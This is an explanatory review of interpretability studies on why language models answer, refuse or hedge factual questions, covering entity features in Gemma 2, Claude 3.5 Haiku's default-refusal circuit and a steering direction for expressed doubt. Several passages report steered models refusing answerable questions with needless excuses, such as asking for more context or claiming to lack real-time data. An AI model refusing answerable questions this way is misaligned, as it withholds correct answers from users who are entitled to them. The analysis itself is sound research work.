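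If the steering prevents the model from recalling the facts, a refusal would fairly describe the model's state during that run, and a lower estimate of its own knowledge would be accurate. If the model is instead responding to an "unknown" signal, it is declining a question that it could have answered.

Several results suggest that the signal is at least part of the explanation. In the 9B model, steering with the unknown-entity feature increased refusals, though less than in the 2B model, while its effect on attention was barely distinguishable from that of random features. The refusal and attention results are only loosely comparable because the refusal tests used stronger steering and full questions, whereas the attention tests used unfinished sentences.

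In the 2B chat model, most of the effect on abstention seems to require steering the tokens after the name as well as the name itself, which supports the same conclusion. Steering those later tokens can't change the name's key, but it can change the query that the key has to match.

Removing a signal can also lower refusals when the model has no facts to recover. Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit did this for unknown names. Che and Li ran a more controlled test. They matched 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones, and the chat model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. They used a direction equal to the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. At each unknown name's last token, they set the strength of this direction to its value for the matched known name, which removed 61% of the gap, or about 17 points.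 Changing a single number can't supply an unfamiliar player's birthplace, so the drop presumably came from changing a signal.

The published unknown-entity feature did much less in the same test, removing 7% of the gap, which Che and Li couldn't distinguish from zero. So this kind of signal seems to matter, but one SAE feature captures little of it. The signal doesn't account for the whole gap either, since giving known names the averaged direction's "unknown" values reproduced only 27% of it.

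The missing-facts explanation could still hold if removing the direction lets more information from the name through, including weak associations. For instance, a surname may suggest a nationality, and that may be enough for the model to attempt an answer. On this view, the model refuses when too little information gets through, whether or not that information is true.

Another experiment by Che and Li bears on whether the known-entity feature controls whether the model can recall facts. They used 500 pairs of questions that were identical except that one used an entity's common name and the other a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for *Battlefield Play4Free*. The chat model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the full residual stream from the common name's last token into the prompt with the rare alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the whole difference. Copying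 only the known-entity feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.0 to 1.6).

So the information that lets the model answer correctly is present at the name's last token, but ordinary variation in this feature doesn't control access to it. The strong steering in the attention experiments may still control that access. Che and Li don't report a matching accuracy test for the unknown-entity feature.

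Tests on known names, with the unknown-entity feature added strongly enough to cause refusals, could separate the two explanations:

| Test | Result if the model registers "unknown" | Result if the facts do not arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode the answer from activations at the final position | The right answer is still there | The right answer is gone |
| Begin the reply with "LeBron James was born in" and let the model continue | "Akron" | Another place, or no place |
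| Restore the outputs of the attribute-extraction heads to their unsteered values | The model still refuses | The model answers |
| Ask which sport the basketball player LeBron James plays | The model refuses | The model answers, since the question contains the answer |

Ferrando and colleagues don't report any of these tests on their refusals. Decoding is the most direct test, but a negative result would be ambiguous. A classifier trained on normal activations might fail on steered ones simply because they look different, so the researchers would need to show that it still works after steering with a random vector of the same length. They should also apply it at the final position, because finding "Akron" at the name would only show that the model had retrieved the fact there, not that the fact had reached the final position.

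The reverse experiment needs no steering. Researchers could ask a chat model the question while blocking attention from the final position to the name, as Geva and colleagues did. A refusal would show that missing facts are enough to cause one. If the model guessed a city instead, something else would have to trigger refusals.

### Asking the model whether it knows a name

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly, "Are you sure you know the player X? Answer yes or no." They steered at the last token of the name and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

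Adding the unknown-entity feature lowered this difference for known names, and adding the known-entity feature raised it only slightly for unknown names. The same test was run with a random SAE feature for comparison, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B.

Without any steering, the model already leaned towards "Yes" for names it could recall nothing about. A shift in logits also doesn't necessarily change the answer. If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers, reducing the difference between their logits from 5 to 4 would lower the probability of "Yes" from 99.3% to 98.2%.

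The question doesn't require the model to retrieve a birthplace or a team, so these shifts fit the idea of an "unknown" signal somewhat better than the idea of missing facts. Missing facts could still explain them, since a model's answer about whether it knows a player might depend on how much it can retrieve about him. The test also can't separate familiarity from an estimate of knowledge, because the question is about the name and not about any particular fact.

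Both interventions pushed the model towards a wrong self-report. They moved it away from "Yes" on names it knew and further towards "Yes" on names it didn't know. Ferrando and colleagues don't report the more useful experiment, which would be to add the unknown-entity feature on unknown names and see whether the false "Yes" becomes a "No".

### A feature that predicts wrong answers

The entity features are active at the name, often before the model has read the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also searched for a feature that tracks whether the model's answer will be right. They looked at the marker that opens the model's turn, just before the reply, because the model may gather information about the whole question there.

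This search used chat models. No Gemma Scope SAEs were available for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so the main result comes from layer 13 of 18 in Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the previous Gemma generation. The researchers discarded every question the model refused and compared the right answers with the wrong ones. The model refused almost all questions about players, so the comparison covered only films, cities and songs.

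They scored each feature with a t-statistic, the difference between its average activations on right and wrong answers divided by the standard error of that difference. As with the entity features, they took each feature's lowest score across the types of name and chose the feature for which this was highest. Unlike the separation score, the t-statistic reflects how strongly a feature is active.

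The selected feature tends to be more active before wrong answers. On test questions, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. With a threshold chosen on separate data, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 72 out of 100. If half of the answers were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would score 67, so 72 is less impressive than it sounds.

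In ordinary web text, the feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a shooting "for reasons unknown", a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a patient whose condition the hospital has not released. It also makes words related to not knowing more likely to come next. Ferrando and colleagues call it an "unknown" feature, but it is distinct from the unknown-entity feature and comes from a different model.

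The feature may still partly track familiarity. Models make more mistakes about unknown names, so a feature that responded only to unfamiliar names would also predict errors. Ferrando and colleagues plot errors about known and unknown names separately, but they report one AUROC for both groups combined. An AUROC for known names alone would better measure whether the feature tracks knowledge of the particular fact.

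Ferrando and colleagues used this feature only to predict errors. They did not report steering or ablating it, and Che and Li's later audit covers the entity features instead. It is therefore unknown whether the feature affects what the model does, especially since the model attempted an answer in every reply in the search. Raising the feature might make the model refuse or hedge, or only make it write words such as "unknown" more often.

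## Claude 3.5 Haiku: refusing by default unless a name is recognised

Ferrando and colleagues began with lists of known and unknown names and looked for features that separate them. A few months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took single questions and traced which features led Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in October 2024, to answer or decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they concluded that Haiku's features for declining are active by default in any chat, and that recognizing a name or topic suppresses them. If that is right, some hallucinations happen because a familiar name suppresses the refusal even though the model lacks the answer.

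### What an attribution graph shows

The MLP in each layer of a language model is hard to interpret because most of its neurons take part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate all of Haiku's MLPs, and substituted it for them to create a "replacement model". *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes this method in detail.

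An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how the replacement model handled one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, and the likely next words. A link from feature A to feature B shows how much A directly raised or lowered B's activation. The researchers start from an output word, follow the links backwards, discard those that contributed little, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

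One of their simpler graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote the word "Austin", and a direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model's answer changed to Sacramento, so the model seems to use the intermediate step.

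The attribution graph doesn't cover everything the model does. Its error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The graph also copies the attention patterns from the real model without explaining them, so it could not show an effect like the one in Gemma 2, where steering with the entity features changed how strongly later heads attended to the name. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by steering the same features in Haiku itself.

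### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Michael Batkin is an invented person. Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt had no chat formatting. When asked in a chat which sport he plays, the same model apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trains the model not to guess when it is acting as an assistant.

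"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the refusal back from its first word, the "I" of "I apologize". Features related to sports promoted the names of sports, but a stronger pathway, running through a group of "can't answer" features, promoted the apology. In other text, these features are active where an assistant corrects a user's premise or says it lacks information.

Two sources activate these features:

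- Features that are active on almost any chat prompt activate them directly. This is the sense in which refusal is the default.
- "Unknown name" features add to the effect. The pieces of Batkin's name and a general "first names" feature activate them, so they too seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

The "unknown name" label comes from the features' place in the circuit, but judging by the text they respond to, they are active on last names in general.

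When the same question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker. Features specific to Jordan suppressed them both directly and by activating "known answer" and "known entity" features. Lindsey and colleagues found that these "known" features respond to questions about people and things the model is likely to know about, and compared them to Ferrando and colleagues' features. With the refusal suppressed, the pathway promoting "Basketball" determined the answer.

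A simplified formula for the "can't answer" activation c is:

c = max(0, h + u − k)

Here h is the input from the chat format, u is the input from the "unknown name" features, and k is the suppression from whatever the model recognizes. With invented numbers, Batkin might have h = 3, u = 2 and k = 0, so c = 5. Jordan might have h = 3, u = 0 and k = 6, so c = 0. An unfamiliar topic with no name in it would have h = 3, u = 0 and k = 0, so c = 3, and the model would still lean towards refusing.

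### Steering the circuit

The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give the probabilities of the reply's first word with and without steering. The strengths in this table are multiples of the features' ordinary activation. A negative strength pushes a feature's activation below zero, which goes further than switching the feature off and never happens in normal use.

| Question about | Features steered | Strength | Among the likeliest first words |
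| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batkin | None | | "I" (start of a refusal) 99.7%, "Chess" 0.01% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 12%, "Hockey" 7% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | "Chess" 88%, "Soccer" 2%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" 91%, "No" 5% |
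| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20 | "Basketball" 99% |

Raising the "known answer" features for Batkin lowered the other two groups of features to about a third of their usual level or less, as expected from the graph. The model then named a sport. Before steering, it was about 10,000 times as likely to begin a refusal as to answer "Chess", but afterwards it was almost six times as likely to answer "Chess" as to begin a refusal.

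All three interventions on Batkin made "Chess" the most likely answer, although Lindsey and colleagues describe the sport as seemingly random. Before steering, "Chess" was the only sport among the five most likely first words. The steering probably removed the refusal and exposed a guess that the wording of the question already favored and that required no information about Batkin.

When the "known answer" features were pushed down for Jordan, the model was likely to reply with a word such as "Hypothetical", "Underspecified" or "Playoffs". The first two suggest the model was treating the question as unanswerable, but "Playoffs" looks more like a bad answer about basketball. The usual apology was not among the most likely openings, so the intervention didn't simply make the model respond to Jordan as it does to Batkin.

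Raising the "can't answer" features for Jordan made a refusal the most likely reply, but the "known answer" features stayed at 90% of their normal level and "Basketball" kept a probability of 34%. The model apparently still had the answer and still represented the question as one it could answer. This is the clearest case in the study of steering that acts on willingness to answer. The "known answer" features come earlier in the circuit, so they would be expected to change little.

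The "unknown name" features are harder to explain with the formula above. Pushing them down for Batkin nearly eliminated the refusal, but pushing them up for Jordan had no effect until the steering was strong enough to break the model. Under the formula, a large enough u should outweigh any suppression. With u = 10, Jordan's c would be 3 + 10 − 6 = 7, higher than Batkin's. In the experiment, however, the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their Batkin level. Either the link from "unknown name" to "can't answer" is weaker than the graph implies, or recognizing Jordan blocks that link in some way that simple addition doesn't capture. Lowering the "known answer" features and raising the "unknown name" features in the same run would help distinguish these two explanations.

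Gemma 2 2B declined to answer a question about LeBron James when steered with its unknown-entity feature, but that steering also covered the tokens after the name.

None of these interventions changed the chat-format features, so the evidence that those features activate the "can't answer" features comes from the graph and from the contrast between the pickleball reply and the apology.

### A paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

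Lindsey and colleagues also used the circuit to examine a hallucination that occurred without steering. As part of this, they asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. It replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The graph resembled Batkin's, with "can't answer" features receiving input from chat-format and "unknown name" features. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan graph were active.

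Steering these features upwards at +5 made Haiku write that Batson was a researcher in areas like computer science who had written several papers, but it still declined to name one. At +15, it described him as an American author known for "The Batson Principle", a made-up work on ethical decision-making in business.

At +5, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features were already at 10% or less, yet the model still did not give the title, so something outside these two groups must have helped to prevent an answer.

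When asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were suppressing the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known" features down far enough, both suppressed groups recovered and the model declined to name a paper.

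Batson and Karpathy have both written papers, and the two prompts differ only in the name. The signal was higher for Karpathy than for Batson, apparently because Karpathy's name is familiar. If the signal tracked whether the model could correctly name a paper, it should have stayed low for Karpathy too, assuming the model couldn't name one of his. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that once the model was set to answer, it produced a plausible guess based on information about his field.

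However, in a longer version of its reply, Haiku attributes the ImageNet paper mainly to other people and then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The "known answer" features were therefore partly right, because the model had a correct answer in its weights, although it produced a more famous title first. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains such errors as cases where the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, which doesn't describe this case well.

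With its "known answer" features steered far below zero, Haiku replied that Karpathy had written many influential papers on deep learning, but asked for more context before it would name one. It still recognized him and knew his field, so the steering hadn't erased its familiarity with the name. Instead, the steering made the model less ready to name a paper. Needing more context was a poor reason to refuse, since anyone who knew of a paper by Karpathy could have answered the question. The refusal prevented a false attribution, but it also withheld a title that the model could have given correctly.

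### Self-knowledge or a guess based on the name

Lindsey and colleagues offer two readings of this circuit under the heading "Meta-cognition, or Lack Thereof?" The circuit could be a simple form of metacognition, meaning that the model has some knowledge of what it knows. It has features for knowing an answer and for being unable to answer, and changing them can make it act as though it knows something it doesn't, or the reverse. Alternatively, the model may only be making a plausible guess about what it knows, based on who or what the question mentions.

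Both readings predict the same replies about Batkin and Jordan, and their predictions differ only when the name is familiar but the particular fact is not. The Karpathy example was meant to be such a case, and Lindsey and colleagues take it as some evidence for the guess.

A guess of this kind can still prevent many errors about unfamiliar names, but not errors about obscure details of famous people, where a confident answer may also seem most believable.

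Lindsey and colleagues describe the "known answer" features as quite general, so they may do more than recognize names. The researchers leave open how the model determines whether it knows an answer, but raise the possibility that separate circuits make this determination and retrieve the answer. The model could then start answering before it has retrieved the answer, which would explain the Karpathy error even if nothing went wrong in retrieving his field or name.

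In a similar case study, Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers interpret this as the model having a skill without metacognitive insight into it. They conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for judging their own knowledge.

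### A partial circuit and very strong steering

The published evidence on refusals covers four people and two questions. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in particular contexts, and can't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes. Even the successful graphs capture a small part of the computation. Anthropic estimated that it took a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, which helps explain why there are so few examples.

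Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of steering, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But the steering had to be very strong. Every intervention in the table above used at least five times the features' ordinary activation, and most used twenty times. They conclude that their features and connections explain only part of the mechanism.

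Steering strength matters because, in Gemma 2, Che and Li clearly changed abstention only when they pushed the unknown-entity feature far beyond its normal range. To test normal values in Haiku, researchers could copy the "known answer" activations from the Jordan prompt into the Batkin prompt and check whether the refusal disappears.

The percentages in the figures give another reason for doubt. On the unsteered Batkin prompt, the "known answer" group was at 28% of its Jordan level, and the model refused. On the unsteered Karpathy prompt, all three groups were at 16% or less, and the model answered. If both figures use the same scale, the "known answer" group was more active for Batkin, an invented person, than for Karpathy, so its level alone can't have determined whether the model answered. Features specific to Karpathy may have suppressed the refusal directly, as Jordan's did.

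### Whether other models refuse by default

Other groups have since built their own tools for attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organizations, report in a review that these tools reproduced many of the original findings in smaller open models, including two-step recall in Gemma 2 2B, where "Texas" features again lead to "Austin". They also warn that each graph shows how a model handled one example, and that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits. Finding a general rule for refusals would mean comparing graphs for many prompts.

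The default seems to vary between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 784 factual questions. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events and got about two-thirds of them wrong.

Kazei then searched an SAE's 32,768 features for any that marked refusals or wrong answers. One feature was active on every refusal and on about half of the wrong answers, and it promoted the word "As", which opens Qwen's standard phrase about its knowledge cutoff. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, and concludes that Qwen answers by default and abstains only when something triggers it, the reverse of Haiku. The SAE accounted for only about half of the variation in the activations, so it may have missed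 a feature for wrong answers.

Kazei attributes the difference to fine-tuning, and groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude and Gemma because it declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly. But a high refusal rate isn't enough to identify the circuit that produces it. The grouping is also doubtful for Gemma 2 2B, which answered about two-thirds of questions about unknown names without steering.

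Che and Li tested a larger Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B, more directly. They used 400 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown name. The model's abstention rates for the two kinds of name differed by about 45 percentage points. Che and Li then swapped the strength of a known-versus-unknown direction at the name's last token between the paired questions. Giving known names the "unknown" values reproduced 89% of the difference, but giving unknown names the "known" values removed only 7% of it.

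Haiku showed nearly the opposite pattern: a "known" signal led it to answer about Batkin, and an "unknown" signal did not stop it from answering about Jordan. The methods differ, though, because steering Llama towards "unknown" also steers it away from "known", whereas raising Haiku's "unknown name" features left its "known answer" features fully active. Other parts of Llama may also have sustained the refusal after the exchange at that single token.

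The 54% chance that Haiku would begin its reply about Jordan with "I" may overstate how often it would have refused, because a reply can open like a refusal and still give an answer. When Kazei steered Qwen towards refusing on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, 97% of the replies opened with refusal vocabulary, but only 30% were refusals and the rest went on to give an answer.

Work on a larger Qwen model suggests that different reasons for declining may share a final stage. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) computed separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, invented names and harmful requests. Steering with any of them also affected abstention on the other kinds of question, and adding a direction could make the model decline questions it should have answered. Haiku's "can't answer" features are similarly broad, responding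 to both faulty premises and missing information. Steering a shared stage like this would change whether the model answers without changing how it represents the name.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognized various names. Refusals rose as recognition fell, but one group of models never refused and always wrote a confident biography. If those models have a signal for unfamiliar names, it doesn't lead to refusals.

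It is unclear whether newer Claude models still refuse by default. Anthropic used attribution graphs in its 2026 safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so the method extends to larger models. The later Claude Opus 5.5 has a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but a model could get a similar score with or without a default refusal. Many names and topics in that benchmark may be familiar to the model even when the answer is not, so a default refusal that familiarity switches off would prevent few hallucinations.

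## A direction for expressed doubt, and its effect on hedging

Steering in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly switched the models between answering and refusing. A model can also hedge, which is often more useful than refusing. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses, then used it to add doubt to answers that were likely to be false.

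Models seldom hedge enough on their own. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged on 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedging therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

### Scoring how doubtful a reply sounds

Ji and colleagues define *verbal uncertainty* from the listener's side. For a reply U to a question C, it is one minus the probability that a listener would give to the proposed answer P after hearing the reply:

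VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Someone who asks for the 29th largest city in England and hears "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" will be less convinced than someone who hears "Bournemouth". The first reply therefore expresses more doubt, whether or not Bournemouth is correct.

A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, stands in for the listener and rates how decisive a reply sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, using a score from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). Expressed doubt is one minus that rating. The judge's instructions give sample ratings for replies to a question about a television episode. A reply that starts with "I think" gets 0.8, one that says the model is not really sure but it may be episode 2 gets 0.6, and one that says the model doesn't know gets 0. A question's score is the average over several sampled replies.

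To check the judge's ratings, four of the researchers rated 50 replies by hand. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the judge's was 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.73 Ji and colleagues found between the human raters.

A refusal gets the maximum doubt score on this scale, so when the average rises, the model may be hedging more, refusing more, or both.

The scale also gives each phrase a single number, although people interpret the same phrase differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged reply might convey. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian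 and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in the most doubtful replies than speakers of the other languages did.

### Finding the direction and steering with it

The direction comes from subtracting two averages, with no SAE involved. Ji and colleagues told each model to hedge if it was unsure, then picked out the questions with the most doubtful replies and those with the most confident ones. At each layer they compared the residual stream **h** at the last token of the question:

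**r** = (average **h** for doubtful replies) − (average **h** for confident replies)

**d** = **r** / ‖**r**‖

Dividing **r** by its length gives **d**, a direction of length 1. If the averages were (3, 5) and (0, 1), their difference **r** would be (3, 4), with length 5, and **d** would be (0.6, 0.8).

The main experiments classed a question as "doubtful" if its average score was at least 0.9 and "confident" if it was at most 0.05. In the judge's sample ratings, a reply that admits to not being really sure scores only 0.4, so the model probably declined to answer most of the time on questions that averaged 0.9. The direction may therefore reflect the contrast between refusing and asserting more than the contrast between hedging and asserting. The two groups also contain different questions, so if the doubtful group has more obscure names or harder questions, the direction will reflect those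 differences too.

Ji and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by adding the direction **d**, scaled by α, to the activations at every token in roughly the second half of the layers. They tested the models on short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. In all three models and on all three question sets, adding the direction raised expressed doubt, subtracting it lowered doubt, and larger values of α had larger effects. Qwen was much less sensitive, which the researchers attribute to its longer activation vectors, since adding a vector of the same length changes them proportionally less.

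One of their examples shows how the reply changes with α. The question is which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River.

| α | Content of the reply |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The Harlem River |
| 0.14 | Uncertain about the third river, but names the Harlem, adding that it is sometimes considered a strait |
| 0.70 | Not certain about the third river, but names the Harlem |
| 1.4 | Unable to verify the name of the third river |

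At the two middle strengths, the model's reply expresses doubt and then gives the right answer, so the steering has changed how the model presents the answer without removing it. At a strength of 1.4, the same direction produces a refusal. We can't tell from this reply alone whether the model could still have named the river.

The direction also transfers between sets of questions. A direction computed from TriviaQA shifted expressed doubt on NQ-Open and PopQA, and the directions from all three sets were similar from the middle layers onwards.

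Using the same kind of judge to choose the examples and to score the results may be circular, because the judge could be responding to some other property of the text in both steps. Ji and colleagues therefore computed a second direction by comparing replies with a list of stock phrases, using an unrelated model to measure similarity. Steering Llama with that direction also shifted the judge's scores. However, the list contains refusals such as "No idea, sorry" as well as hedges, so this check can't separate hedging from refusing.

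They conclude that a single direction governs expressed doubt. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) found that assertiveness in Llama 3.2 models split into two directions at right angles, one emotional and one logical. Steering with the emotional direction affected accuracy broadly, while steering with the logical one had more local effects. A direction that works for steering may therefore combine several others.

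### When doubt in words and variation in answers disagree

To decide whether a reply expresses the right amount of doubt, Ji and colleagues needed a separate measure of how unsure the model is. They used *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it gets the same question repeatedly. They sampled ten replies, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

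H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. In one example, the question is when McDonald's sold one million burgers. Four replies declined to answer, three gave a date in the mid-1950s, and each of the other three formed a group of its own. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.42. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if no two did.

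If models put their uncertainty into words faithfully, semantic entropy and expressed doubt would rise and fall together. These are the correlations before any steering:

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The most important mismatch is an answer that varies between samples but always sounds sure, since many of these answers are false. But part of the disagreement comes from repeated refusals, which have low entropy. When asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, the model declined ten times out of ten. This gave it the maximum expressed doubt and an entropy of 0, though Ji and colleagues regard the behaviour as appropriate. Llama 3.1 8B refused this consistently on 31% of PopQA questions, compared with 1% on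 TriviaQA and 3% on NQ-Open, which helps explain the correlation of 0.05. Refusals can't explain every low correlation in the table, since Mistral refused about as many PopQA questions as Llama 3.1 70B (15% and 14%) but had a far lower correlation.

Newer models have the same problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how well a model's wording matches the consistency of its answers. A score of 0.5 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

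Entropy is an imperfect guide to what a model knows, because a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. When asked to divide a third by a half, the model repeatedly took "a third" to mean 3 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds, with an entropy of 0.

### Adding doubt in proportion to the gap

The correction method steers each question by a different amount. With s for semantic entropy divided by its maximum, and v for expressed doubt, the strength is

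α = s − v, but never below 0 or above a fixed maximum

For the McDonald's question, s is 1.42/2.30 ≈ 0.62. The steering strength would be 0.52 if the model's replies had an expressed doubt of 0.1, and 0 if they had an expressed doubt of 0.8. The method can therefore add doubt but never remove it, even when a model hedges an answer that it gives consistently. It also steers only the replies that a simple classifier flags as probable hallucinations, based on entropy and expressed doubt.

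The vector **d** is the same for every question. The method uses α and the detector to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't, so it relies mainly on the entropy measurement for this. It could work well even if the direction carried no information about what the model knows.

Averaged over the three sets of questions, the method had these effects on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of questions | Before | After | Change in points |
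| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% | −2.1 |
| False and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% | −10.1 |
| False but hedged | about 0% | 3.4% | +3.4 |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% | +8.8 |

Confident false answers fell by 10.1 points, or almost a third. Hedging accounts for only 3.4 of those points, and the other 6.7 come from a drop in the total number of false answers. Correct answers also fell by 2.1 points, and the drops in false and correct answers together make up the 8.8-point rise in refusals. That is a large rise for a method whose stated aim is nuanced doubt instead of refusal, but it is what one would expect if the direction mainly contrasts refusals with plain answers.

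Hedging's contribution varies between datasets. It accounted for 6.5 of the 14.0 points on NQ-Open and 1.6 of the 12.1 points on PopQA, where refusals rose from 43% to 56%.

The added refusals fell disproportionately on wrong answers. Coverage fell from 80.9% to 72.1%, while accuracy among answers rose from 60% to 64%. The share of all questions answered correctly fell by 2.1 points, whereas withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it by about 5.3. This share doesn't reflect needless hedging, because a hedged correct answer still counts as correct. There was probably little needless hedging, since average expressed doubt on correct answers rose only from 0.17 to 0.20.

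The method lost some correct answers because the entropy measure was noisy. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model correctly named Auroras Encore in each of the sample replies that Ji and colleagues print. But the replies also included details that varied, such as the jockey and the finishing time. The entropy was 1.83, so the method added doubt, and the model replied that it had no real-time data, which a question about a 2013 race doesn't require. Gemma 2 gave the same irrelevant excuse under steering.

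The results for the other models follow the same pattern, but the mix of hedging and refusing differs:

| | Confident false answers | Of which fewer false answers | Of which now hedged | Refusals | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% to 29.1% | 11.5 | 6.3 | +13.4 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% to 34.6% | 5.0 | 8.5 | +5.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% to 23.5% | 2.7 | 3.5 | +4.0 | −1.2 |

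Qwen is the best example of steering that produces hedges. When Ji and colleagues raised the maximum steering strength from 3 to 5 on TriviaQA, confident false answers fell to 18.6%, compared with 37.9% without steering. All false answers, hedged or not, fell only to 32.9%, so 14.3 points had become hedged guesses. Correct answers fell by only 0.7 points. The correct answers that Qwen lost had an average entropy of 1.98, compared with 0.43 for those it kept, so the losses were mostly where the entropy measure directed the steering.

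### Random vectors and predicted scores

Ji and colleagues ran two further experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that help separate the effect of the direction from that of the scores. In one, they replaced the direction with random vectors but kept the strengths and the detector. In the other, they kept the direction but replaced the measured scores with predictions from linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on activations. The probes use activations at the last token of the question, so they need no repeated sampling.

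| Confident false answers | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 23.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Real direction, measured scores | 19.0% | 26.2% | 21.6% |
| Random vectors, measured scores | 20.1% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| Real direction, predicted scores | 22.3% | 28.5% | 29.7% |

Random vectors improved results on TriviaQA by 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 for the real direction. The 1.1-point difference is about 11 questions in a test set of 1,000. The real direction beat random vectors by much more on the other two sets, by 9.0 points on NQ-Open and 7.2 on PopQA. Averaged over the three sets, a little over half of the improvement depended on using the real direction.

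Random vectors probably help because the method applies them to replies its detector flags. If most of those replies are false, nearly any disturbance can reduce errors, either by causing a refusal or by producing a different guess that happens to be right. Ji and colleagues don't report refusals or correct answers for the random vectors, so we can't tell which happened. Increased hedging doesn't seem to be the reason, since average expressed doubt on incorrect replies barely moved with random vectors (from 0.37 to 0.38 on NQ-Open) but rose to 0.54 with the real direction. The real direction therefore has a specific effect on expressed doubt, though the fall in confident errors overstates it.

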